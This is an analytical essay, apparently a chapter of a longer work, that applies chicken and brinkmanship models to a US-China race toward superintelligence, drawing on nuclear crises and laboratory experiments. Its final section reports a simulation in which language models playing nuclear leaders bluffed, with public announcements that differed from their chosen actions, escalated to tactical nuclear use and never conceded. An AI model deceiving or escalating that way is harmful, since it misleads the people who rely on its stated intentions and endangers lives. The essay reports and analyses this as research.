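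Hendrycks and colleagues place the episode after Germany's defeat, when the Americans had no rival to beat to the bomb. Compton's memoir, however, dates his conversation with Oppenheimer to 1942, when a German bomb still seemed possible, and he wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity. His view shows that a dangerous rival does not force everyone to accept double-digit risks.

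### Whether racing is brinkmanship

Brinkmanship in Schelling's sense means creating risk deliberately, but AI companies mostly build better models because the models are useful, and any danger is a side effect. Kenkel and Schram make a similar point about Western arms for Ukraine. The arms carry some risk of a wider war, but Western governments send them to help Ukraine fight, not to frighten Russia with that risk.

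In a "contest of capabilities", the more resolute side does not always take the greater risk, because how easily each side can act also matters. A government with plentiful chips might race harder than a more resolute one with few.

Racing could still put pressure on a rival without any intent to threaten, as Schelling's accidental threats do. This requires both sides to recognise the danger and regard it as worse than giving in, which is one of Powell's conditions for applying his model. An official who would truly rather be dead than Red does not meet that condition. For that official, P is no lower than S and the critical risk is 100%, so no amount of danger is a reason to yield.

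The states must also be able to adjust the risk. A government can lengthen safety tests or delay a training run, though in the United States it would have to act through private companies. It cannot know how much each change improves safety, but Schelling's climbers do not know how slippery the slope is either. Even if catastrophe came suddenly at a fixed level of capability, the risk would still grow gradually if nobody knew where that level was, because each advance would have some chance of reaching it.

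Such a threshold would differ from Powell's crisis in that the danger would come from moving forward, not from the passage of time. Two states could then stop where they were and face no further risk. In a crisis where time is dangerous, they have a reason to finish quickly. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, uses this incentive to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively. A government that took the same view of AI might rush to finish, which would be a terrible mistake if speed were the main source of danger.

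The comparison with brinkmanship is weakest in its assumption that yielding removes the risk. A nuclear crisis generally becomes less dangerous when one side backs down. If China withdrew from a race to superintelligence, the United States could carry on and might still lose control of what it built. In the notation of the previous section, yielding reduces the shared harm from c2 to c1, not to zero.

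Raising c1 makes states less willing to yield. With the chicken payoffs, c1 is 10 and c2 is 60. If c1 rises to 15, T falls to 65 and S to 25, and the critical risk rises from 57% to 62% because yielding avoids less of the danger. If c1 rises to 40, S and P are both 0, so the game is no longer chicken and a state facing a determined racer gains nothing by holding back.

The danger of war fits the brinkmanship model better than loss of control does. If two governments confronted each other over Taiwan or an attack on a datacentre, either could reduce the risk of war by backing down, and both would probably understand this. Loss of control could also fit the model if the demand were for both sides to slow down, because meeting that demand would reduce the danger from both projects. If the demand were only for the rival to stop, the winner's own project would keep running.

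### When leaders do not believe in the risk

One objection to applying brinkmanship models to AI is that leaders feel no pressure from a risk they do not believe in. The probabilities in the formula are each player's own estimates, and Ellsberg treated both risks and payoffs as subjective. Suppose a race carries a 20% risk of disaster and each state would accept 10%. Both would stop if they knew the true figure, but if both estimate the risk at 1%, neither has a reason to stop, and they will run the full 20% risk without either trying to outlast the other.

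Nuclear brinkmanship has faced a similar objection. A contributor to *Policy Roundtable II-5*, from the international security scholars' forum RJISSF, points out that Schelling's idea assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the classic example of such a war, arguing that Europe's leaders did not simply lose control of events in 1914. Yet he also found, as Powell reports, that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed nuclear war could come without either side deciding to start one. That belief put pressure on them whether or not it was correct.

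AI makes such a belief harder to form. The hitchhiker can feel the car speeding up, but a training run about to go badly wrong may look much like a safe one from outside, and perhaps from inside too. Experience doesn't settle the matter quickly either. Schelling remarked that someone who survives a round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that the next advance in AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe or no risk. If nothing goes wrong, the leader's estimate of the probability that the danger was real should fall only from 50% to 49.5%.

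Believing in the danger may not stop a racer either. Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom in double digits, yet their companies are still building frontier models. Their critical risks may be above 10%, or they may think that if they stopped, someone else would run the same risk without them.

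## Commitment tactics and the use of apparent irrationality

In brinkmanship, each player tries to outlast the other while both can still stop. A player can also try to win by giving up the ability to stop. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave the best-known example in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. He imagined a driver who turns up drunk, puts on dark glasses and, once the car is going fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then has to swerve or crash. Kahn noted that the tactic fails if the other driver isn't looking or has also thrown out their own wheel.

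### Why losing an option can help

With the chicken payoffs used so far (70 for racing alone, 60 for mutual restraint, 30 for holding back alone and 0 for mutual racing), an irrevocable American commitment to race makes Beijing yield without changing Beijing's payoffs. Beijing can get 60 or 70 only if the United States holds back. Once the United States has committed to racing, Beijing gets 30 if it holds back and 0 if it races.

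Governments can rarely remove an option, but they can attach a penalty to it. Against a rival that is certain to race, Washington's payoff is 30 higher if it yields than if it collides, so a penalty of more than 30 for yielding would make its threat to stand firm fully credible. A penalty of 20 would leave yielding 10 better than colliding, so the threat would not be fully credible, but Washington's critical risk would rise from 57% to 86%.

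A commitment also works only if the rival notices it in time. Suppose Beijing will race unless it sees that Washington cannot stop. Committing gets Washington a payoff of 70 if Beijing sees the move and 0 if it doesn't, while yielding guarantees 30. Committing is better only if Beijing has at least a 43% chance of seeing the move.

If both states commit before either sees the other's commitment, they are certain to collide, so deciding whether to commit is also a game of chicken. In the table below, if both states wait, they play the ordinary game, in which each state's average payoff is 52.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

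| | Beijing waits | Beijing commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington waits** | 52.5, 52.5 | 30, 70 |
| **Washington commits** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium of this larger game, each state commits about 37% of the time. The chance of a collision rises from about 6% to 16%, and each state's average payoff falls from 52.5 to about 44. Both states would be better off if neither had the tactic, although each would like to be the only one with it.

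Commitment tactics depend on the game being chicken, since Beijing would race anyway in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Even in chicken, a rival might refuse to yield out of anger, a possibility that laboratory experiments can test.

### Burnt bridges, agents and machines

Schelling argued that a bargainer's strength can come from the power to bind itself. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that wants its position will have to fight for it. This works only if the army had no other way out, the enemy knows the bridge is gone, and the enemy can still retreat. In the most famous case of this kind, Hernán Cortés scuttled his ships on the Mexican coast in 1519 largely to stop his own discontented men from sailing back to Cuba, rather than to influence an enemy.

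A bargainer can also hand the decision to someone less willing to compromise. In Schelling's example, a driver who threatens to sue over a dented car may be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to keep its reputation for future accidents. Delegation works only if the agent has its own reasons to stand firm and the person who appointed the agent can't overrule it.

A machine that retaliates without human approval gives leaders no chance to change their minds. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it, so the device is useless as a deterrent. In the 1980s, the real Soviet Union deployed a milder system, Perimeter, which could send launch orders to missiles after a strike had killed the leadership, though officers in a bunker still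 had to approve. Moscow kept Perimeter secret for years, so frightening Washington was probably not its main purpose. A likelier purpose was to let Soviet leaders wait out an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Automatic systems need extremely reliable sensors, since nobody may be able to call off the response to a false alarm.

### Public pledges and audience costs

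A leader can make retreat politically damaging just by promising in public not to retreat. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic damage a leader suffers by making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (James Fearon, 1994) builds a theory of crises on this idea. In its model, two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who accepts this growing cost shows resolve, but the cost can also lock in a leader who would not originally have fought. A side wins if it alone is visibly locked in, but the two may go to war if both are locked in before either learns how resolved the other is.

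In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for this process in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. They concentrated on cases that should have suited the theory, such as the Suez crisis, which involved a clear ultimatum. Leaders almost always tried to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched an earlier threat, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also doubt that authoritarian governments think about democratic threats the way the theory requires.

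Their article draws on earlier work by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in twentieth-century crises where a threat created a commitment the threatener didn't already have. Leaders used vague phrases such as "grave consequences" partly because threats also help them find out how far the other side will go, and a leader who commits early cannot act on what they learn. Vagueness also makes retreat easier. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there.

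Even cases that seem to support the theory can be misleading. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Lord Salisbury's government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which made it hard for Britain to back down, and France gave way. But Snyder and Borghard point out that the British public and hardliners in the cabinet were already demanding firmness, so the publication may have added little.

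Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 from great-power crises that ended without war. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev replied that Trachtenberg was partly attacking a claim the theory does not make, because the theory does not specify which kinds of regime can generate audience costs. Leaders' caution is also ambiguous evidence, since they may avoid firm pledges because they fear the consequences of breaking them.

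Other methods have given the theory more support. Michael Tomz found in survey experiments that people disapprove of a president who makes an empty threat, even after accounting for their views on the policy. A later survey by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that this disapproval falls sharply if the president can point to new information. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimated audience costs country by country and found that higher ones encourage leaders to start disputes but would bring more peace overall. Public pledges probably make backing down more politically damaging, but the historical cases suggest that the damage is seldom great enough to decide a crisis.

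### The madman theory

If a rival believes that a leader prefers disaster to defeat (P above S), the leader's threat to stand firm is credible without a tactic like throwing away the steering wheel. Ellsberg examined this possibility in another of his 1959 lectures, "The Political Uses of Madness". Schelling remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him ten dollars is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

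Richard Nixon named this idea the madman theory. According to a memoir by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) recount in *The Madman Myth* that he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head at the Soviet ambassador and say that the president was out of control.

In October 1969 Nixon secretly ordered American forces onto a higher nuclear alert. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes nearly three weeks of activity by bombers, air defences and missile submarines. In one operation, 18 B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew towards the Soviet Union and circled near its border.

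The Soviet ambassador reported that Nixon was becoming emotional and unbalanced about Vietnam, but Moscow made no concessions. The CIA saw no sign of acute Soviet concern, and the Los Angeles Times article *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* raised the possibility that Moscow had not noticed the alert at all, in which case it could not have worked as a threat.

State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not determine whether Nixon ordered the 1969 nuclear alert to frighten Moscow over Vietnam, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. The alert may instead have been a warning to the Soviet Union not to attack China, with which it was fighting over their border. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained afterwards that he could not judge the operation's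 success because he did not know its objectives, and Soviet leaders could hardly have been expected to understand the signal better than he did.

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge Nixon's alert both ineffective and dangerous. Commanders resisted or ignored some of his orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, in ways that suited their own organisations. A president who pretends to be out of control still needs precise control over the forces he uses to do so. Nixon and Kissinger did not give up the idea, however. In a 1972 conversation published by the National Security Archive (2023), Kissinger was still describing a strategy of making the other side think "we might be 'crazy'".

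One failed signal cannot show whether a reputation for madness generally helps. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2020) measured leaders' reputations for madness by how often news reports applied words for madness to them, then compared those reputations with military disputes in the following year. The data covered 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of states and 759 disputes. The figures below come from McManus's corrected results.

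Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to become targets of disputes. On average, one state has a 0.7% chance of starting a dispute with another in a given year. The estimates imply that this would rise to about 6% if the other state's leader had such a reputation. When these leaders started disputes themselves, their targets were also more likely to respond in kind, with the estimated chance rising from an average of 42% to about 59%. The first result held up in many alternative tests, but the second almost disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five years.

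A slight reputation for madness did reduce resistance, but only when the leader's country held less than about 40% of the two states' combined military capabilities. McManus concludes that the data give the madman theory little support. The data do not prove that the reputation itself caused the trouble. Saddam Hussein features in many of the most influential observations, and states had other reasons to confront him. McManus did control for how many disputes each leader had recently started.

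McManus's explanation is that madness makes threats more credible but promises less so. A rival gives way in order to be left alone, but a madman may keep making demands. Suppose Beijing therefore thinks that yielding to an erratic American president is worth half as much as usual, so S falls from 30 to 15. Beijing would previously have yielded if it thought the president was at least 57% likely to stand firm. It now has to think this is at least 79% likely, so the president has to look much more determined to make up for looking untrustworthy.

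That problem is smaller if the apparent madness is confined to one issue. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus distinguishes leaders who rationally pursue extreme goals from those who do not weigh consequences, and madness that appears only in some situations from madness that is a permanent trait. Having extreme goals on a single issue is the most useful type of madness, because a rival that gives way on that issue can expect peace.

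Joshua Schwartz is more sympathetic to the theory. His five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) found that perceived madness gives leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly harms them at home. That harm can weaken their bargaining position, since a foreign government may wait for an unpopular leader to give in.

Schwartz sees this pattern in Donald Trump's tariffs. In 2017 Trump reportedly told his trade negotiator to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". In 2025 he imposed tariffs on most of the world, then paused many of them when businesses and investors became alarmed. He later cut tariffs on China from 145% to 30% without getting specific, substantive concessions in return. Schwartz argues in Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* that backing down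 may have revealed that Trump was less crazy than he wanted his adversaries to think.

### Counterparts in the AI race

Leaders' vows to win the AI race and companies' vast investments in it may already be serving as commitment tactics. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Beijing can easily see these vows, but they set no deadline and don't define winning, so a president could sign an agreement to slow down and claim to have kept the promise by announcing that America had already won. Trump's later remark that he doesn't mind guardrails left room for such a move.

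The domestic penalty for backing down may be small too. *Trade Rage* describes a survey experiment in which a hypothetical president threatens another country with tariffs and either backs down or goes ahead. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down. If they see AI as an economic contest, a president who broke a vow to race might lose little support, or even gain some. Investors and AI companies would be more likely to punish him.

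Money that is gone whatever happens does not bind anyone, even though investment looks like a stronger commitment. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American datacentres over four years, at a White House event. If Washington irrecoverably spends 20, its four payoffs fall from 70, 60, 30 and 0 to 50, 40, 10 and −20. The differences between them do not change, so its critical risk stays at 57%.

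An investment commits its owner only to the extent that it would lose value if the owner held back. If restraint would make the datacentres worth 20 less, S falls from 30 to 10 and the critical risk rises to 86%, which makes Washington harder to intimidate. But R also falls, from 60 to 40, which makes a treaty less attractive. The size of the loss depends on the kind of restraint. Under a limit on training more powerful models, the chips could still run existing ones for paying customers. A ban on large datacentres would cost their owners far more.

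A government that claimed it could not stop its private laboratories would be using delegation in Schelling's sense, but neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have tried this as a bargaining tactic. American companies would make good agents because they have strong reasons of their own to keep going, but Washington would struggle to show that it could not overrule them. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their largest training runs, and Congress could go much further. Beijing would be even less convincing. In 2020 its regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group, set to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Either government's claim would be harder still to believe because, as Snyder and Borghard note, people tend to see an opponent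 as more unified than it is.

Hardened datacentres for frontier AI are still mostly a proposal, although the 2025 White House plan called for high-security ones for military and intelligence use. They are more like a stronger bumper in Chicken than a commitment tactic, because they would reduce the damage from a collision but a state could still switch them off as easily as any other datacentre. If protection from sabotage raised Washington's payoff from mutual racing from 0 to 20, its critical risk would rise from 57% to 80%. This calculation does not address whether a rival would carry out a threat of sabotage.

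Automated retaliation for an attack on an AI project is still hypothetical. The nearest precedent is MonsterMind, a programme that Edward Snowden described to *Wired* in 2014. He said the US National Security Agency was developing it to detect cyberattacks and strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers often route their operations through computers in other countries, so the system might strike the wrong country. It was also secret, so it would have been useless as a deterrent, like the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*. For nuclear weapons, by contrast, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

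A leader could also cultivate a reputation for madness by seeming indifferent to losing control of superintelligence. This tactic has a flaw that Nixon's version lacked. Yielding would not protect Beijing from an American project that went wrong on its own, so the more reckless a president seemed, the less Beijing would gain by leaving the project alone, and at some point it would gain nothing.

### When a move was not meant as a threat

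Companies and politicians make most of these moves for commercial or domestic reasons. Companies build datacentres because they expect customers, and politicians promise victory because voters like to hear it. Even open displays of unpredictability may be aimed at a domestic audience. In August the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) suggested that Trump was doing openly towards Iran what Nixon had done in secret. Ghosh (2026), in *Who the Madman Theory Is Really For*, had argued in April that Trump was promoting the madman theory to Americans, not to Tehran. A rival that attributes such behaviour to domestic or commercial motives has no reason to treat it as a commitment.

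A move made for domestic reasons can still be informative. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* uses a model and a survey experiment to argue that a leader's conduct at home can affect how resolute foreigners expect that leader to be. The effect is strongest when the domestic choice is prominent and has downsides like those of an international crisis. A leader struggling to stay in power is probably not performing for foreign governments, which makes the behaviour more revealing. By that reasoning, Beijing might learn more about American resolve from a president's refusal to slow AI development after a deadly accident at home than from repeated vows.

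If a move removes the option to yield, the motive for it does not affect the payoffs. A country whose economy depends on ever-better AI might be unable to slow down, even if nobody planned it that way. But a government that does not realise it has committed itself will not warn its rival in time. Washington and Beijing could both become committed in this way before either had a chance to yield.

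## How people and governments have played chicken

The United States and China have not yet had a crisis over AI, so evidence about how one might go has to come from elsewhere. Researchers have had students play chicken in laboratories since the 1960s. Governments have played something like it in nuclear crises, most dangerously over Cuba in 1962, when both sides committed themselves before either understood what the other had done.

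### Chicken in the laboratory

Rapoport and Chammah had pairs of students play chicken repeatedly, and varied the penalty for a crash while keeping the other payoffs fixed. The students swerved more often when the penalty was larger, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. With the payoffs used earlier (4, 3, 2 and 0), each driver holds course a third of the time in equilibrium. Lowering the crash payoff from 0 to −7 reduces that to a tenth. But the equilibrium describes a single game, and students who play each other repeatedly can also reward and punish each other.

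Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tried to prevent this by changing opponents from round to round and keeping them anonymous. Their 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played with payoffs of T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each player holds course 40% of the time. When participants played without outside advice, the results came very close to that prediction.

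| Outcome | Mixed equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold course | 16% | 15.9% |
| One swerves | 48% | 49.7% |
| Both swerve | 36% | 34.3% |

The averages are a little misleading, because only seven of the 16 sessions settled near the mixed equilibrium. In the remaining nine, players in one role yielded more often than players in the other, and in three of those the imbalance grew during the session.

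Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, found a similar contrast in hawk-dove, the biologists' name for chicken. When they matched players within a single pool, play converged closely on the mixed equilibrium. Play moved towards one side standing firm and the other giving way when they split the same people into two pools and matched each player with someone from the opposite pool. The second arrangement is the better comparison for the United States and China, which always face each other from the same two positions. But the students had many rounds to learn who would yield, while two governments racing to superintelligence might have only one round.

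Behaviour also depends on how the experimenter presents the game. Colman (1979), in *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, had 80 students at the University of Leicester play 30 rounds in fixed pairs, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Some saw only a table of points, some played for money, and others imagined they were wholesalers sending vegetables to an island by sea or air. Air was faster, but if both wholesalers chose it, the goods had to wait for a bigger plane and both firms did badly. The students swerved about 40% of the time, compared with 50% in the mixed equilibrium for those payoffs.

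Students playing to win money swerved about half the time, while those given a story about a vegetable business swerved only about a third of the time, although the payoffs were identical. Colman had expected the business story to encourage risk-taking, because people admire it in business. If that carries over to governments, officials who think of AI as a commercial race may be bolder than those who think of it as a nuclear crisis. The payoffs explained only about half of the variation in students' satisfaction after each round, so many evidently cared about something else, perhaps beating their partner.

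The students in these experiments risked little. In Colman's experiment, each player still received a payoff of 1 after a crash, and Duffy and Feltovich's participants earned about $15 on average, including $5 for showing up. The 15.9% crash rate is therefore a poor guide to how often leaders would collide if a collision meant catastrophe. The experiments are more useful for comparing versions of the game.

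*Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person, and Two-Person Games of Chicken* (Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir, 1997) compared two-person chicken with a four-person game and a contest between two teams of two. In the team contest, each player played chicken with their own teammate as well as with the other team. In all three games, players could signal before each round whether they meant to cooperate. The teams cooperated considerably less than players in either of the other games. Coordination was just as difficult in the four-person game as in the team contest, so Bornstein and colleagues attribute most of the teams' extra competitiveness to the structure of team conflict rather than the number of people.

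Governments are teams too, and their members disagree about who should bear the harm from a confrontation. Talking may help them less in chicken than in a stag hunt. When teams of three talked among themselves and with their opponents before deciding, every team in a stag hunt avoided conflict, but not all teams playing chicken did. Teams in a stag hunt compete only out of fear, which a convincing promise to hold back can remove, but in chicken such a promise makes racing more attractive to the other side.

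### When a mediator gives advice

Duffy and Feltovich also tested whether outside advice could help. In half of the rounds, each player received a private computer-generated recommendation to swerve or hold course. Players knew how the computer generated the recommendations and could ignore them. Each group of participants received one of four kinds of recommendations.

| How the computer chose its advice | Advice followed | Crashes |
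|---|---|---|
| Tells one player, chosen at random, to swerve and the other to hold course | 67% | 11.3% |
| Adds a one-third chance of telling both to swerve | 73% | 14.0% |
| Tells one to swerve 80% of the time and neither the other 20% | 54% | 19.2% |
| Tells both to swerve 80% of the time and only one the other 20% | 60% | 16.9% |

The last kind of advice would have earned the players the most, an average of 6.8 each, if they had all followed it. But a player told to swerve could work out that there was an 8 in 9 chance the opponent had been told the same. Swerving would then earn about 6.6 on average, and holding course would earn 8. Participants followed this advice hardly more often than they would have by chance. With the first kind, a player told to swerve knew that the other had been told to hold course, so swerving would earn 3 and holding course would earn 0.

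A mediator between two AI powers would face the same constraint. With the payoffs used for the AI race (70, 60, 30 and 0), tossing a coin to decide who may race would give each state an average of 50, less than the 52.5 it gets in the mixed equilibrium. Under the best symmetric scheme that gives neither state a reason to disobey, the mediator would tell both to hold back 60% of the time and otherwise pick one at random to race. If both obeyed, each would average 56 and they would never race at the same time. But Duffy and Feltovich's participants, with only a few dollars at stake, ignored about a quarter of even the advice they followed most. A government told to hold back while its rival raced would have far more reason to ignore the advice.

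### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to offset America's large lead in long-range nuclear weapons. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President Kennedy could accept the missiles, bargain over them, blockade the island, bomb the sites or invade. Khrushchev could remove the missiles, bargain, finish installing them or challenge a blockade.

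By then both leaders had made it harder for themselves to swerve. Kennedy had warned publicly in September that offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues, but Khrushchev had approved the operation months earlier and the first missiles were arriving. On 16 October, in a meeting he was secretly taping, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that he didn't care. *Blundering on the Brink*, a 2023 article by Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok that draws on newly declassified Soviet military files, describes a badly planned operation that relied on palm trees to help hide the missiles. Khrushchev expected to present Kennedy with a finished deployment and had no good plan for what to do if the missiles were discovered sooner.

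Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Two days later his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had just blinked. That remark helped make the Cuban missile crisis the standard example of chicken, but no ships were about to collide. The journalist Michael Dobbs traced the ships' positions for *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) and found that the Soviet ship Kimovsk, which was carrying missiles, had turned back the day before Rusk spoke, hundreds of miles from the blockade line.

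The bargaining that ended the crisis was partly secret. Khrushchev first offered privately to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, then publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave within a few months, as long as Moscow kept this part of the deal secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, and American officials spent years denying there had been a trade.

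To the public it looked as if Kennedy had won T and left Khrushchev with S. With the secret trade included, the result was closer to a compromise. Kennedy may even have been willing to accept the trade publicly. Rusk disclosed in 1987 that the president had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose it openly. The concession may not have made Khrushchev yield, since fear of war seems to have influenced him more than the offer to remove the Jupiters. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali's *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), which draws on Soviet archives, concludes that he had already decided to withdraw when he heard about Robert Kennedy's offer.

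That fear was reasonable, since neither leader fully controlled his own forces. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about. An American invasion force might have met nuclear fire on the beaches. On 27 October alone:

- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without asking Moscow.
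- Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory near Alaska, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear-armed missiles.
- American ships dropped practice depth charges to force up the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Witnesses disagree about how close he came to firing.

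Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We Haven't Got But One More Day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, and argue that both sides lost control over the risk. Their model fits the crisis better than a single choice between swerving and holding course. The single-choice game captures the leaders' preferences, since each would rather have backed down than fought a nuclear war, but it leaves out the blockade, the secret deal and the junior officers. These largely determined how the crisis went.

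Brinkmanship describes the danger better, though it makes the leaders sound more willing to use danger than they were by the end. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president later put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war at between one in three and even. Under the critical-risk formula, a leader who knowingly accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster must think the gap between victory and disaster is at most three times the gap between victory and yielding. It is hard to believe that Kennedy saw nuclear war and missiles in Cuba that way. More likely, he never meant to accept the whole risk. When the U-2 was shot down, he put off the retaliation his advisers had planned, and he kept looking for a trade. The blockade and the preparations for an invasion put pressure on Khrushchev, but both men spent the final weekend trying to reduce the risk.

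### What larger sets of crises show

Political scientists have tried to find out how typical the Cuban crisis was. In *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing worked out how each side ranked the possible outcomes in more than a dozen crises between 1898 and 1973, then matched the rankings to games. Only some of the crises fitted chicken. Others looked like prisoner's dilemmas, and in several the two sides had different kinds of preferences. In one such game, which they named "called bluff", one side would rather fight than yield, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the other would rather yield than fight, as in chicken.

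The earlier example in which Washington yields to a less worried Beijing is a game of called bluff. In practice, however, a government cannot directly see how its rival ranks the outcomes. Historians know who backed down, and can too easily conclude from this that the loser had always preferred yielding to fighting.

In 2013, Sechser and Fuhrmann examined whether nuclear weapons help states extract concessions, and found that nuclear states' coercive threats had not succeeded more often than other states' threats. In the same journal that year, Matthew Kroenig addressed a different question, whether a larger arsenal helps in a nuclear crisis, and reported that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win.

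| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 200 compellent threats, 1918–2001 | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1945–2001 |
| Comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons | States with larger and smaller arsenals |
| Success means | The target complies with the demand | The state achieves its basic aims in the crisis |
| Success rates | 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without | 54% with the larger arsenal, 15% with the smaller |

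Kroenig's explanation comes from brinkmanship theory. A state with more weapons can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so P is less terrible for it and it will accept more risk. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that a nuclear threat over something like a disputed border is rarely believable. They also found no clear advantage from nuclear superiority in their own data.

Neither set of figures is conclusive. Nuclear states may make more ambitious demands than other states, which would lower their success rate even if the weapons helped. Kroenig's 20 crises become 52 observations because he counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and some crises involve several pairs. Those observations are not independent, so a different reading of a few crises could change the result. A dataset must also record Cuba as a success or a failure for each side, which hides the trade over the Jupiters.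 On balance, Sechser and Fuhrmann's larger sample gives good reason to doubt that having a powerful weapon automatically makes a state's demands effective. Neither study covers sabotage or attacks on weapons programmes, which have a separate historical record.

None of the nuclear crises in these data ended in nuclear war, but that does not prove they were safe. If each of Kroenig's 20 crises had carried an independent 10% risk of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 12% chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them. At 3% each, the chance would have been 54%.

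The absence of collisions from the record also makes firmness look like a better policy than it is. With the payoffs for the AI race, a state that stands firm gets 70 if its rival yields and 0 if they collide, but in a record without collisions it never gets 0. Payne (2026) similarly suggests in *AI Arms and Influence* that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may be more fragile than it seems, because historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use.

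### Language models in simulated crises

A simulation can include collisions that have not happened in history. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both models publicly announced an action and then chose their actual action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents occasionally made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

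At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war was much rarer than tactical use, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

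Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but it escalated sharply in games with a fixed end and won 75% of those. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story, because each scenario had a different story. Gemini, the model that most often described unpredictability as a strategy, won only a third of its games. The madman strategy has a similarly disappointing record among human leaders, but a tournament among three models is weak evidence for a general pattern.

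Unlike chicken, these games always produced a winner, even when they reached all-out nuclear war, so a collision was not clearly the worst outcome for both players. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards aggression by telling them that an opportunity might not come again. A model that escalates under those conditions may just be responding to how the game was set up. Payne's results are good evidence that these models can bluff and escalate in a contest built this way, but not that a president would do the same.

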